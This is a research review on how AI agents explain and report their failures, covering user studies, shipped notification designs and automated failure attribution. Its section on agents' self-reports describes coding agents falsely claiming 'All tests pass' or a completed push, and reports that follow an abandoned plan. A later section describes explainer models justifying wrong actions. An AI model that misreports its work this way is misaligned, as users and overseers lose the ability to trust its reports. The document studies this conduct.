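Twelve people with experience of agents accepted almost half of the wrong answers, even though they knew their job was to judge the answer and had the agent's whole record open. This refutes the idea that a complete list of actions lets users catch an agent's mistakes. The study cannot establish how often users in general would miss them, because the sample was small, all the participants worked for one technology firm, and the researchers had chosen questions that a single screenshot could not settle.

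The study is even less able to show that a design makes no difference. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit. If the new interface raised the share of errors caught from 54% to 71%, users would catch only four more of the 24 wrong answers, and a few careless judgements could hide that gain. "No meaningful effect" here means that the researchers did not find one.

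The interval for speed includes zero, so the new interface may not have saved any time. The interval for confidence in missed errors barely excludes zero, and this was one of several subsets that the researchers compared. The result is based on 11 missed errors with each interface. Some of these presumably came from the same people, which would make the true uncertainty larger than the interval indicates. On its own, this result would justify little more than running a bigger study.

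In a similar study, Zhang and colleagues tested their tool, which picks out the pages an answer depends on and opens them live, with the agent's filters and searches still in place. Fourteen people at a university worked through eight answers from a web agent, half of them wrong. The study compared the tool with an ordinary chat answer that linked to its sources, and both versions listed the agent's steps. Participants had to submit the correct answer, which is harder than judging whether the agent's was right.

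Among tasks that people got right, the tool cut the average time from 168 seconds to 130. When the agent had been wrong, people submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with the tool and 17 of 28 without it, and the difference in accuracy over all tasks was not significant. Confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Zhang and colleagues did not report confidence separately for missed errors, but they saw some people check that the agent had taken the expected actions and then accept its answer without examining whether those actions were correct. Both this study and the previous one were small and tested different tools, and both found faster checking and higher confidence, with at most a modest gain in accuracy.

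### Before there is a failure to explain

Magentic-UI's wrong answers were silent failures, so its users had to work out whether anything had gone wrong. In some tasks, an agent can detect that it has failed. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on web games that reveal a password when the player succeeds. The agent kept trying until it had the password, and it revised its plan in 52.9% of games, which is close to its failure rate. Most questions about ticket prices or films offer no such signal, so the agent has to decide when to stop without one.

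*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work through a computer's command line and found that they almost always tested their own work. When a test pointed to an error, it was right 93% of the time on average, but nearly four in ten wrong results passed. A reported failure is therefore usually real, but the lack of a report is much weaker evidence that the work is correct. Users may not catch the errors that agents miss. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), many people who watched OpenAI's browsing agent Operator did not notice its errors when they happened.

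An agent can state an assumption without knowing that anything is wrong. "Youth price not found, used an estimate of $24" is neither a diagnosis nor an ordinary action report, and it would have given the aquarium participants the one fact that half of those affected missed. The agent would still have to recognize its assumptions and pick out the important ones from the dozens that any web search involves. The lists in these studies were written by hand, so they don't show whether software can do that. Two participants in the third study sensibly became suspicious when a list was very short, but a longer list of trivial assumptions would prevent that suspicion.

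The agents in these studies ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* describes Magentic-UI's successor, which still shows the agent's reasoning and actions. The largest of its browsing models completes more than 90% of the tasks on a common test of web browsing. If an agent is right 90% of the time and its users catch 13 of every 24 errors, as in the third study, they will miss about five wrong answers in every 100 tasks. The real figure could easily be higher, because the study's participants were assigned to look for errors, while someone whose agent has been right nine times in a row has little reason to open the list of actions.

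## Notifications from agents that work while the user does something else

Users gain little from delegating a task if they have to watch the agent the whole time. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that eight of the 12 participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to leave the agent running, do other work and come back to review the result.

No known experiment has compared language-model agents' notifications that state the cause of a failure with ones that omit it, but two studies from 2026 come close. One varied the stated cause, but AI agents rather than people read the messages. The other tested people, but its notifications differed in much more than the cause.

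*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) compares three kinds of error message that software tools return to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two: a generic notice, a stated cause, and a cause with a repair step. When an agent lacked a permission or had reached a rate limit and the message gave only the cause, agents gave up without a repair in at least 89% of trials. For a missing permission, naming the login tool raised recovery to 53%, compared with 28% for "Please re-authorize to continue." But when a message told the agent to run a terminal command that was no use to it, deleting that step and leaving only the cause raised recovery by 37.5 percentage points. People would probably do better with the cause alone, since most know how to log in again.

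### A spreadsheet agent that makes deliberate mistakes

*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu et al., 2026) tested how a background agent should report to a busy person. Thirty participants solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The agent had three columns of 16 scores to fill in each eight-minute session, and the researchers told it to make two random mistakes per column. Participants earned 1 point for each arithmetic problem and 3 for each correct score in the spreadsheet, and lost 12 for each wrong score.

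Participants worked two sessions without the agent and two with each of three interfaces. The plainest showed the agent's messages in a chat window behind the browser. Another added a small display on top of the browser with short summaries of the agent's state. The full Sidekick interface also showed a screenshot and used colour to indicate whether the agent was in trouble. When the user returned to the spreadsheet, Sidekick summarized what the agent had done and replayed its actions.

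To set the colour, an AI model checks whether each action worked by comparing screenshots from before and after it. The display turns yellow after more than three failed actions in a row, orange after more than six, and red after more than eight, when the agent also pauses. In the researchers' example, the red message explains that the agent got stuck after one column because someone or something had closed the reference table. With this diagnosis, the user can respond by reopening the table.

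| Average per session | Chat only | Chat and text display | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 148.3 | 138.9 | 162.6 |
| Spreadsheet score | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Errors in the spreadsheet | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Switches between tasks | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds on the agent's work per switch | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

People left significantly fewer errors with Sidekick than with either of the other interfaces. A wrong score earned 15 points less than a right one, so leaving 1.2 fewer errors than chat users accounts for about 18 of the 19.5 extra points Sidekick users earned on the spreadsheet. Sidekick users didn't check on the agent significantly more often or for longer, and they did as well on the arithmetic. Their total score was higher than that of chat users, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.079).

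People scored no better with the text display than with the chat window. One participant said its unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine", and another found it impossible to calculate and read the text at the same time.

In interviews, 21 participants praised Sidekick's colours. But two wrong scores in a column would not normally turn the display yellow, because that takes at least four failed actions in a row. The colours probably helped people notice a stuck agent, while the summaries and replays exposed the wrong scores. Chang and colleagues tested these features together, so they can't separate the effect of the colours from that of the summaries and replays. They also can't show what the stated cause contributed, partly because the text display also summarized the agent's state and could have mentioned a cause.

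People caught more of the agent's errors, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three interfaces. This is reasonable because the agent had the same instructions to make mistakes in all three.

### What shipped products send

Commercial agents tend to send a short status first and give any cause elsewhere. Kiro's *Agent Notifications* describes alerts from Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, that appear even when the user is in another application. "Action Required" means that the agent needs input or approval, such as permission to run a command. "Success" means that it has finished, and "Failure" means that it has hit an error, for example while creating a specification. Warp's *Agent Notifications* lists almost the same types (Complete, Request and Error) for Warp, a terminal program that can run several coding agents. Clicking an alert takes the user to the agent's session.

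ClickUp, a project-management service, explains failures in a log that the user has to open. In *Let AI Agents show their reasoning and error feedback*, a customer, Ferreyra Arce, described an agent that should have started after a comment but did nothing and gave no error message. An employee replied that the activity tab now explains why an agent failed or decided not to start. According to ClickUp's *Super Agent Activity*, "Failed" in the log means that the agent did not complete one or more steps, and "Skipped" means that something it needed was unavailable. ClickUp's *Super Agents Activity* adds that users can expand an entry to see which tools ran and when and, for some actions, the agent's explanation of what it did.

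A log helps only if people know to look at it. In *Automation Error Notifications and Workspace Alerts*, ClickUp customers asked for failure alerts in the app and by email. One of them, Joseph Plaizier, complained that agents were "failing silently" and that his team found "a strange error code" when they investigated.

Microsoft's *agents error messages*, a reference page for the company's Security Copilot, comes closest to a full explanation. If an agent exceeds its capacity, the user sees a message with that reason and advice to try again later. The page lists two possible causes, too little capacity for the customer's needs or a temporary peak in demand, and explains how to check which applies. But it lists no message for an agent that can't start because its trigger is missing, so the user would have to notice that nothing had happened.

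The table sorts these messages by the four kinds in the train example.

| Product | Message | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro | "Failure" alert | Bare status, or an action report if it names the failed task |
| Warp | "Error" alert | Bare status |
| ClickUp | "Failed" entry in the log | Bare status |
| ClickUp | Expanded entry with the tools that ran | Action report |
| ClickUp's reply to Ferreyra Arce | Explanation of why an agent failed or did not start | Diagnosis |
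| Microsoft | Capacity limit reached, try again later | Diagnosis and action recommendation |

The documentation for Kiro and Warp describes the types of event but not the full wording of the alerts, so the alerts may contain more detail. A bare status may also be enough for a programmer at a desk, who can open the session and read the error, but it is less useful to someone on a train with a phone.

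### When the agent just stops

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* shows how people reason when an agent fails and tells them nothing. The 31 participants, who had never used an agent, each did two tasks with OpenAI's Operator or Manus, another commercial agent. They planned a holiday, made slides for a talk, or decided how to spend $2,000 on their own development. The researchers chose tasks they knew to be simple and feasible.

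Fourteen participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected bot. Operator then usually froze without an error message or any advice. Some participants thought the website was incompatible with Operator, others blamed their own computer's security settings, and others thought they had done something wrong. One participant said, "I didn't realize it was failing", and put this down to not knowing the platform.

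These guesses lead to different remedies. Someone who blames their security settings may loosen them, which will not unblock the website and may expose the computer to other risks. With the message "The slide website is blocking automated visitors", they would have tried a different website or agent. One participant regretted not troubleshooting more, because they could have made up for the agent's failure to recognize its own limits.

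Operator also sometimes asked for help without clearly explaining why. To use Google Slides, it needed the user to take over the browser, sign in and return control. Some participants thought they were being asked to make the slides themselves. One compared this to giving someone a job and having them throw it back. Operator recommended the right action, but people misunderstood the request because they didn't know why it needed help.

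Despite these problems, people rated the agents generously. Operator's average usability score was 88.8 out of 100 on the holiday task and 69.8 on the slides, where it often got stuck. The researchers suggest that novelty may partly explain these ratings. They recommend that agents distinguish between work that is complete, blocked or uncertain, detect repeated failures, and return control to the user when they stall. Some participants wanted regular progress reports, while others wanted only the final result, and one called the amount of text overwhelming.

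### Progress reports in a car

The strongest evidence for regular reports comes from *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 45 employees of a car company. Each participant sat in a full-size model of a car and read requests aloud to a voice assistant. A short task took 26 seconds and had three steps, such as finding a McDonald's on the way to work. A long one took 45 seconds and had six steps, including finding a contact's address in an email and adding a charging stop.

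In one version, the assistant made a clicking sound, displayed "I am planning" and stayed silent until it had the result. In the other, it reported its plans and intermediate results every five seconds, aloud and on a screen. For example, it told the driver that it had found the contact, then his address, and then that it was checking the battery. Every participant used both versions, with a short and a long task each time, once while parked and once during simulated driving. They drove by clicking a mouse to keep an on-screen car in its lane.

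| Rating | Effect of progress reports | Parked compared with driving |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (1–7) | 1.2 points faster | Felt faster in both, with the largest advantage for long tasks while parked |
| Trust (1–7) | About 0.3 points higher | Not separable, because people rated trust after doing both |
| Task load (0–100) | About 4 points lower | No significant difference in the effect |

The assistant took equally long with and without reports, but the wait felt much shorter with them. Without reports, people rated its speed 4.10 on short tasks and 3.62 on long ones. With reports, the ratings were 5.19 and 4.97, so the longer wait also lowered the rating less.

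People's task load was slightly lower with the reports (p = 0.034), mainly because they were less frustrated. Kirmayr and colleagues had expected it to be higher, since each report demands some attention. Mental demand, which matters most when driving, did not differ significantly between the versions. The researchers collected only ratings and did not measure how well people kept to their lane, so the experiment can't show whether the reports distracted people from driving.

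The rise in trust is small and uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.60 points. It can't reflect a difference in reliability, because both versions ran the same scripted tasks and never failed. The experiment therefore tests progress messages, not diagnoses. A progress report could still help a user catch a mistake, though Kirmayr and colleagues did not plant any errors to test this. For example, a driver who hears that the assistant has found the wrong Lukas can object before it starts the navigation, whereas a driver who hears only the final result may already be on the way to the wrong town.

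In interviews, participants wanted detailed reports from a new assistant and fewer once it had proved reliable. Even then, they wanted detailed reports for unfamiliar, ambiguous or high-stakes requests, such as sending an email. Many also asked for a way to mute the assistant, and some found the idea of repeated announcements during a podcast annoying. Participants gave these opinions after an hour in a simulator, so their preferences might be different after months of use.

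### Waits too short for other work

Many agents take a few minutes, which is too long to sit and watch but too short to get into something else. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call these intervals micro-waits. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, interviewed 12 engineers, designers and researchers at a large technology company about their most recent waits.

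Ten of the 12 participants said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. One had seen an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But most found the trace illegible, and watching it often felt like a waste of time. One person said they missed the end of a run "all the time", even when they were watching for it. Eleven also reported switching to other work during waits, and seven turned to their phones or social media, sometimes for longer than they had intended.

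Interviewees wanted something useful to look at while they waited, but not pop-ups, so Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second chat window beside the agent's own. Sidecar reads the agent's trace and the work in progress, and lists decisions the agent made without instructions. If a user asks for an app to organize shared meals, for example, Sidecar might point out that the agent chose a formula for calculating the number of dishes from the number of guests. It also suggests ideas the user hasn't considered, such as tracking allergies. The user can ask Sidecar questions or draft the next instruction there, but Sidecar can't change the work.

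A language model generated Sidecar's suggestions during the run, typically in about 1.5 seconds each, whereas the lists of assumptions for Magentic-UI were written by hand. Sixteen people tried Sidecar, eight to build small web tools and eight to make short videos. Each worked for about 15 minutes with it and 15 without it, and could do other things while the agent worked.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
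|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Feeling of fragmented attention (1–7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Feeling of progress during the wait (1–7) | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

As the last row shows, people found the waits twice as demanding with Sidecar as without it (p = 0.003), although the waits were about as long. Some of the extra effort went into thinking about the task, which participants welcomed. The rest went into working out what a suggestion meant and how it related to the agent's work. One participant said new suggestions kept arriving while they were still following up the previous one. A designer with no coding background was shown choices about an algorithm when she wanted to know where the agent had got its fonts and spacing.

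It is less certain that Sidecar helps people catch mistakes. Six participants noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One realized that the agent was building a different game from the one they now wanted, and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person hadn't understood what the agent was doing until the finished interface appeared. But Pu and colleagues planted no errors and did not score the finished work, so we don't know how many bad decisions people missed or whether Sidecar's lists left out important ones.

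It is also unclear how much the lists mattered, because Sidecar also gave people a place to chat and take notes. It made 112 suggestions, 54 about decisions and 58 offering new ideas, and people opened 45 of them. Many participants also said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the agent's code, so not all of their time on the agent's tab went to checking its work. Five said novelty contributed to their interest.

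### Interrupting early or interrupting often

The longer an agent waits before it reports a problem, the less the user can do about it. Wang and colleagues point out that background agents often return control only after they have begun or completed an action with real consequences. If the train agent asks "Saturday 13 March?" before it pays, the user can correct the date in seconds, but after the payment they have to ask for a refund.

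Making users responsible for checking on an agent can leave them unsure when to look. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), this was true of six of the eight participants, even though they could take control of the agent's screen at any time. To catch an error as it happened, they had to keep watching, and one participant said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself". After an error, participants typically went through the history from the beginning to find it, corrected it and had the agent redo the work from there.

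But an agent that reported every error would often interrupt users about errors it would recover from on its own. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 1,259 runs of agents that browse the web and edit documents, and found 1,403 errors. The agents recovered from 725 of these (52%) without help. The trace showed the agent recognizing its mistake in 553 of those recoveries, but not in the other 172.

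A rough calculation shows when an early alert is worth it. Let *i* be the cost of an interruption, *d* the extra damage if the alert comes late, and *q* the share of alerts that concern a fault the agent would not fix by itself. An early alert costs *i* every time. If the agent first tries to recover and reports only when it can't, the cost is *i* + *d*, but only in a share *q* of cases. The early alert is cheaper on average if *i* is less than *q*(*i* + *d*), which means

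*d* > *i*(1 − *q*) / *q*.

The recovery rate in *When to Intervene?* gives a *q* of 0.48, so an early alert is worthwhile if the delay would do slightly more damage than the interruption. If half of the alerts were false alarms about actions that had worked, *q* would fall to 0.24, and the delay would have to do about three times as much damage as the interruption. An alert about a wrong date just before a payment easily meets this threshold, but an alert about a web page that fails to load the first time does not, because the agent loses only a few seconds by trying again.

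The calculation assumes that people read every alert, and they may stop if most are unnecessary. Warp shows at most two alerts at once, and they disappear after a few seconds, though a mailbox keeps a copy. When one agent directs several others, Warp leaves the subordinate agents out of its in-app notifications so that their status changes don't clutter the mailbox. If a subordinate agent needs approval, the user has to notice this in a status bar or in the main agent's record. Leaving these agents out reduces interruptions, but a blocked agent might wait a long time before anyone notices.

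Another way to avoid needless alerts is to wait for several failed actions in a row, as Sidekick does. This works well when an agent keeps clicking a dead button, but it would miss a silent failure such as the train booked for the wrong day. To catch such failures, the agent has to alert the user based on what is at stake rather than on signs of trouble, for example by asking the user to confirm any purchase.

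A reassuring notification such as "Success" may make a silent failure harder to catch, because users who check the agent's work only when something seems wrong have no reason to look. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed a visible check, and sometimes it had a defect that the checks did not catch. People readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent ones, and were often highly confident when they missed them. In earlier interviews, one person said they scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked, and another said they didn't look at much of its work "unless it is not working".

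When an agent interrupts the user, its message has to make sense to someone who has not followed the work. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) found that 52% of agents' replies failed this test. Reminding the agent that the user had seen only the conversation barely helped, with 50% still unusable. The failure rate fell to 43% when the agent also received a list of what to include: an answer to the user's latest message, what it had done, the result, the next step, where to check the evidence, and an explanation of any name the user had not seen before. An agent that followed this list would write a good action report with a recommendation, but the list doesn't include the cause of a failure.

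## How often the stated cause is the true one

In most of the robot experiments, the researchers made sure the stated cause was true. In real use, the agent, or a second system reading its trace, has to find the cause. This is easy when a payment service returns an error saying the card has expired, because the agent only has to pass that on. But booking the wrong date produces no error message, and an error message in the trace may be unrelated to the failure, like the rate limit in Yan and colleagues' example of the missing web page.

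### What agents report about their own work

A self-report is an agent's account of what it did, written after the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, September 2026) compared self-reports with logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 sessions in which developers had worked with coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. The agent's last message in each session served as its self-report. The software around the agent logs every tool call, such as opening a file or running a command, so the log doesn't depend on what the agent writes.

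A language model split each report into claims. If a claim named a file or a command, a simple rule matched it to the first logged action that contained the name. A claim that the agent had not touched a file counted as supported if no logged action touched that file. The rules did not resolve slightly more than half of the claims, so a language model looked for a matching action for those. Each claim could match at most one action.

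On average, the reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions. A low share is expected, because the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, enough to cover at most 7% of them, and few people would want a message that lists all 59. More importantly, the reports were about equally incomplete whether or not the work was good. Reports on code that developers later changed or removed left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than other reports did.

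The researchers also tested how much of the log another language model, acting as the reader, could reconstruct from the report alone. It listed the actions that the report implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands, and its average F1 score against the real log was 0.20. The claim that a reader can recover about a fifth of what an agent did is based on this score. The shortness of the reports again explains much of the low score. A reader who lists four actions out of 59, all correct, has perfect precision but a recall of 7%, which gives an F1 of only 0.13.

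Both figures measure what reports leave out, not how often they are false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure falsehood by having a language model judge whether the log supported claims, but the model's judgments failed a check against a human coder's. The coder rejudged 99 of the claims and found support for 36% of them, while the model had found support for 67%. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall finding that 35% of claims lacked support. The model's leniency also affects the 9.4% figure and probably makes it too high.

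Some of the hand-checked claims were plainly false, of the kind that users complained about on Reddit. One agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log ended with a command that only shows which files have changed. A user who believes that the tests passed will probably look for the fault in the wrong place.

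### Reports that follow the plan instead of the work

Many agents write a plan before they start, and their reports tended to drift back towards it when the work had gone differently. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure this by subtracting how well a report matches the log from how well it matches the plan, so a positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the work. Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit a function and run the tests. It reads the file and edits the function twice, but never runs the tests. Its report states that it edited the function and ran the tests. Both reported steps appear in the plan in that order, which gives a match of 1, but only one appears in the log, which gives a match of 0.5. The report therefore scores +0.5.

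Across 2,327 sessions, reports did not generally favour the agent's plan. The median score was zero, and 38.7% of scores were positive. But scores rose as agents carried out less of their plan (rank correlation 0.55), and when agents had departed from it most, their reports mostly resembled the plan they had abandoned.

Part of this rise comes from how the score is defined. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, whatever the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the score can't be positive. But the score doesn't have to be positive when the agent changes course, since the report could describe the new course.

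Developers were no more likely to rework the code after the agent left its plan, so leaving the plan was not itself a sign of trouble. But if a session like this fails, the report may describe steps the agent never took, and a cause inferred from those steps will be wrong.

### When another model writes the explanation

A designer might have a separate model explain an agent's actions, hoping for more honest explanations. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested this arrangement with an agent that tracked electricity demand in Germany and raised or lowered generation to match. At each step, a language model received the agent's estimate of demand, its forecast and its chosen action, and wrote one sentence explaining the action.

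The researchers gave each of three models 20 actions that counted as wrong because the agent had moved generation in the opposite direction to the next change in demand, although its own planner had an option that went the right way. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20 actions, and Gemini justified 19. The paper's headline figure of 80–95% is therefore the share of wrong actions that a model fluently justified instead of questioning. The justifications gave correct quantities but typically presented the mistake as a way to save costs or smooth out demand.

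This rate of false explanations can't be generalized. The researchers asked the models why the agent had chosen the action, which presupposes a good reason, and told them to leave out the mathematics. They did not try a neutral question. The models had only a forecast of demand, not what happened next, so in some cases they may have had no way to tell that the action was wrong. With 20 cases per model, the true rate for GPT-4o could be between 58% and 92%, and the researchers did not record how they picked the cases. All three models are old. No human operators took part, so the study can't show whether these explanations would have misled anyone.

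The weakness in the question would be easy to avoid. Raval and colleagues suggest asking the model whether the action was justified or having it compare the action with the next-best one, but they tested neither idea.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

Failure attribution means automatically identifying the step or component that caused a run to fail. An attribution system receives the run's trace and looks for the decisive error. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

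In one example, a team of agents had to count how many films appeared in two top-ten lists. A browsing agent found the lists at step 12. At step 16, a second agent compared them but overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth on one list. The wrong number first appeared at step 19, when the team answered five instead of six, but the decisive error was at step 16. In longer runs, the error and the wrong answer can be much further apart.

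The standard benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, in which people have marked the decisive step and the agent responsible. Software assembled 126 of the teams, and researchers designed the other 58 by hand. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best method found the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). Results have improved a lot since then, and the most accurate recent systems include DeFA and the one in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026).

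| System | Runs | Right step | Right agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | All | 52.7% | 72.3% |
| Bakish and colleagues, August 2026 | Automatically assembled teams | 55.2% | 71.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, August 2026 | Hand-designed teams | 29.3% | 63.8% |

Both systems first link each step to the earlier steps whose results it used, then trace the failure back along these links. The links help even a strong model. On the automatically assembled teams, Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 46.4% of runs from the raw log and in 55.2% with the links. Failures in the hand-designed teams are harder to trace, probably because their runs tend to be longer.

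Identifying the agent that caused a failure is much easier than identifying the step that caused it, but much less useful, because a user who learns that "the browsing agent made a mistake" still doesn't know what to fix. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o identified the right agent in 60% of the runs by hand-designed teams of agents, but the right step in only 7%.

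Even identifying the right step is closer to an action report than to a diagnosis. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, tests for the type of error as well as the step. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the benchmark's creators inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, so they know the cause. On 300 of these runs, DeFA found the right step in up to 80.3% but the right type of error in at most 41.0%. A notification based on DeFA would therefore give the right step far more often than the right reason. The 80.3% may overstate how well DeFA finds natural errors, because a single inserted error in an otherwise sound run is probably easier to spot. Methods that had found the right step in fewer than a third of Who&When runs found it in around 70% of runs on Who&When Pro.

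A system can even score well without reading the trace. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, collected failed runs by customer-service agents and found that always blaming the last step matched 67% to 96% of the labels. Most of these agents had given up while the task was still possible. No single action had ruined the run, so by convention the label went to the point where the agent stopped. The researchers could confirm a decisive step by replaying the run in only 66 of 596 failures (11%), and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance.

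### Testing a diagnosis by replaying the run

A system that only reads a trace can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. An agent might misread a date at step 5, correct it at step 8 and fail at step 30 for another reason. The misreading would seem a plausible cause even though it didn't contribute to the failure.

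The way to find out is to correct the suspected step and see whether the run then succeeds. A careful version of this test has four parts:

1. Restore the agent and everything it was working on to their state just before the suspected step.
2. Replace that step with a corrected one and let the same agent carry on alone to the end. Repeat this several times, since an agent may act differently on each attempt.
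3. Restore the same state, repeat the original step and let the agent carry on, the same number of times.
4. Subtract the success rate of the unchanged reruns from that of the corrected ones.

Take the agent that booked the train to London for Saturday instead of Friday. One diagnosis blames the step at which it clicked on the calendar. Another blames an earlier step at which it sorted the trains by price. With invented numbers, the test might give these results:

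| Suspected step | Success after correction | Success when unchanged | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on Saturday in the calendar | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | +50 points |
| Sorted the trains by price | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 points |

The unchanged reruns sometimes succeed because the agent notices the wrong date on the payment page and goes back. Without them for comparison, the correction based on the second diagnosis would seem to fix the booking 30% of the time, although sorting by price did not contribute to the failure. Ten reruns is also a small sample. If every rerun had a 50% chance of success, with or without the correction, two sets of ten would still differ by 20 points or more about half of the time, and by 50 points or more about 4% of the time.

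The test depends on restoring the state accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one and compared what followed with the original run. The saved files were identical, but the continuation differed in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The files did not record how far the program had got in its sequence of random numbers, so different tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that position too, all 24 matched. The differences never changed the final result in this experiment, which used a fixed program instead of a language model, but they could in others. Outside a simulation, it may be impossible to restore the state, for example after an email has been sent or a website has changed.

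### A proposed cause that did not hold up

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used replay to test diagnoses of Magentic-One's failures. Magentic-One is the Microsoft system that also appears in Sheng and colleagues' study. GPT-4o read each failed run, proposed a cause, and wrote a correction to the plan or to an instruction. The system then reran three times from the point of the correction.

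In one case, the agents had to find out when the Tri-Rail train that carried the most passengers on 27 May 2019 was due in Pompano Beach, Florida. GPT-4o concluded that the run failed because the browsing agent had not found a data file. Given a correction to open the file, the agent did so, but the run still failed. The agent had already opened the file in the original run, so the supposed cause had never occurred. A user who received this diagnosis might have searched for the file and sent the agent a link, with no effect.

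Ma and colleagues report results for three sets of web research tasks. Together they cover 234 tests:

| Outcome | What happened | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | At least two of the three reruns succeeded | 49 (21%) |
| Partially validated | The agents made the correction and got clearly further, but mostly still failed | 16 (7%) |
| Refuted | The agents made the correction and got little or no further | 46 (20%) |
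| Inconclusive | Anything else, often because the agents did not carry out the correction | 123 (53%) |

Among the 111 tests with a clear outcome, refuted diagnoses (41%) were nearly as common as validated ones (44%). GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones would presumably do better. But these categories don't account for how often unchanged reruns succeed, so some validated diagnoses may come from runs that would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

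More than half of the tests were inconclusive. In one, the browsing agent's corrected instruction was to jump to the bottom of an article and look for a link to a research paper. The agent had no tool for this and scrolled down one page instead, so the test did not show whether the diagnosis was right. After the researchers added the missing tool, the system could solve the task.

### How well current models diagnose failures

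*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) applied the full test, with unchanged reruns, to 13 models in October 2026. The failures came from a simulated online shop in which agents handled refunds, product recalls and stock. The agents ran on small models and faced traps such as an outdated refund policy or two customers with the same name. The study kept 62 failures that the agents rarely avoided when they tried again.

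Each of the 13 models received the full record of a failed run, but not the reason it failed. The model had to name one step and one replacement action for it. The same agent then continued five times from the new action and five times from the original one.

Grok 4.7's corrections raised the agents' success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points to 55.8%. Claude Haiku 5.5's corrections raised it the least, by 32.3 points, but the gain was 47.4 points when that model could reason for longer. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant, so their order means little. There were five failures that no model repaired.

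In the unchanged reruns, Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action, and the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Without this comparison, more than a quarter of random guesses would have seemed to fix the failure. Always blaming the last step did well against the labels in Naagarajan and Streif's collection but badly in this test. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 points to 28.1 when it had to choose the last step every time.

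The test scored only each model's replacement action, not the diagnosis of one to three sentences that it also wrote. A model could therefore score well by choosing the right action but give the wrong reason for it, and a notification to the user would contain that reason. Diagnoses were also inconsistent. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures twice, it chose the same step both times in only 74% of them.

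These rates come from one simulated shop and from failures that a single correction could often repair, so they may not apply to browsing or coding agents. They do suggest that the best current models miss a large share of causes even when they know a run has failed and can read all of it. Whether such diagnoses help users on balance depends on how much harm the wrong ones do, as in the calculation for robot operators.

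### Why one failure can have several true causes

Two different diagnoses of the same failure can both be correct. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step makes the run succeed, so both steps pass the replay test, but a benchmark with one label per run would mark one of the two diagnoses as wrong.

This happened in one of the 62 failures, in which an agent handling compensation for late deliveries sent the customer an incomplete email. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of each model's five reruns, compared with one in five when nothing was changed. Three models instead made the agent look up an order at step 34, which worked in up to three of five reruns, compared with none without the change. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at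 step 42, and all five of its reruns failed, although three of five had succeeded with the original refund.

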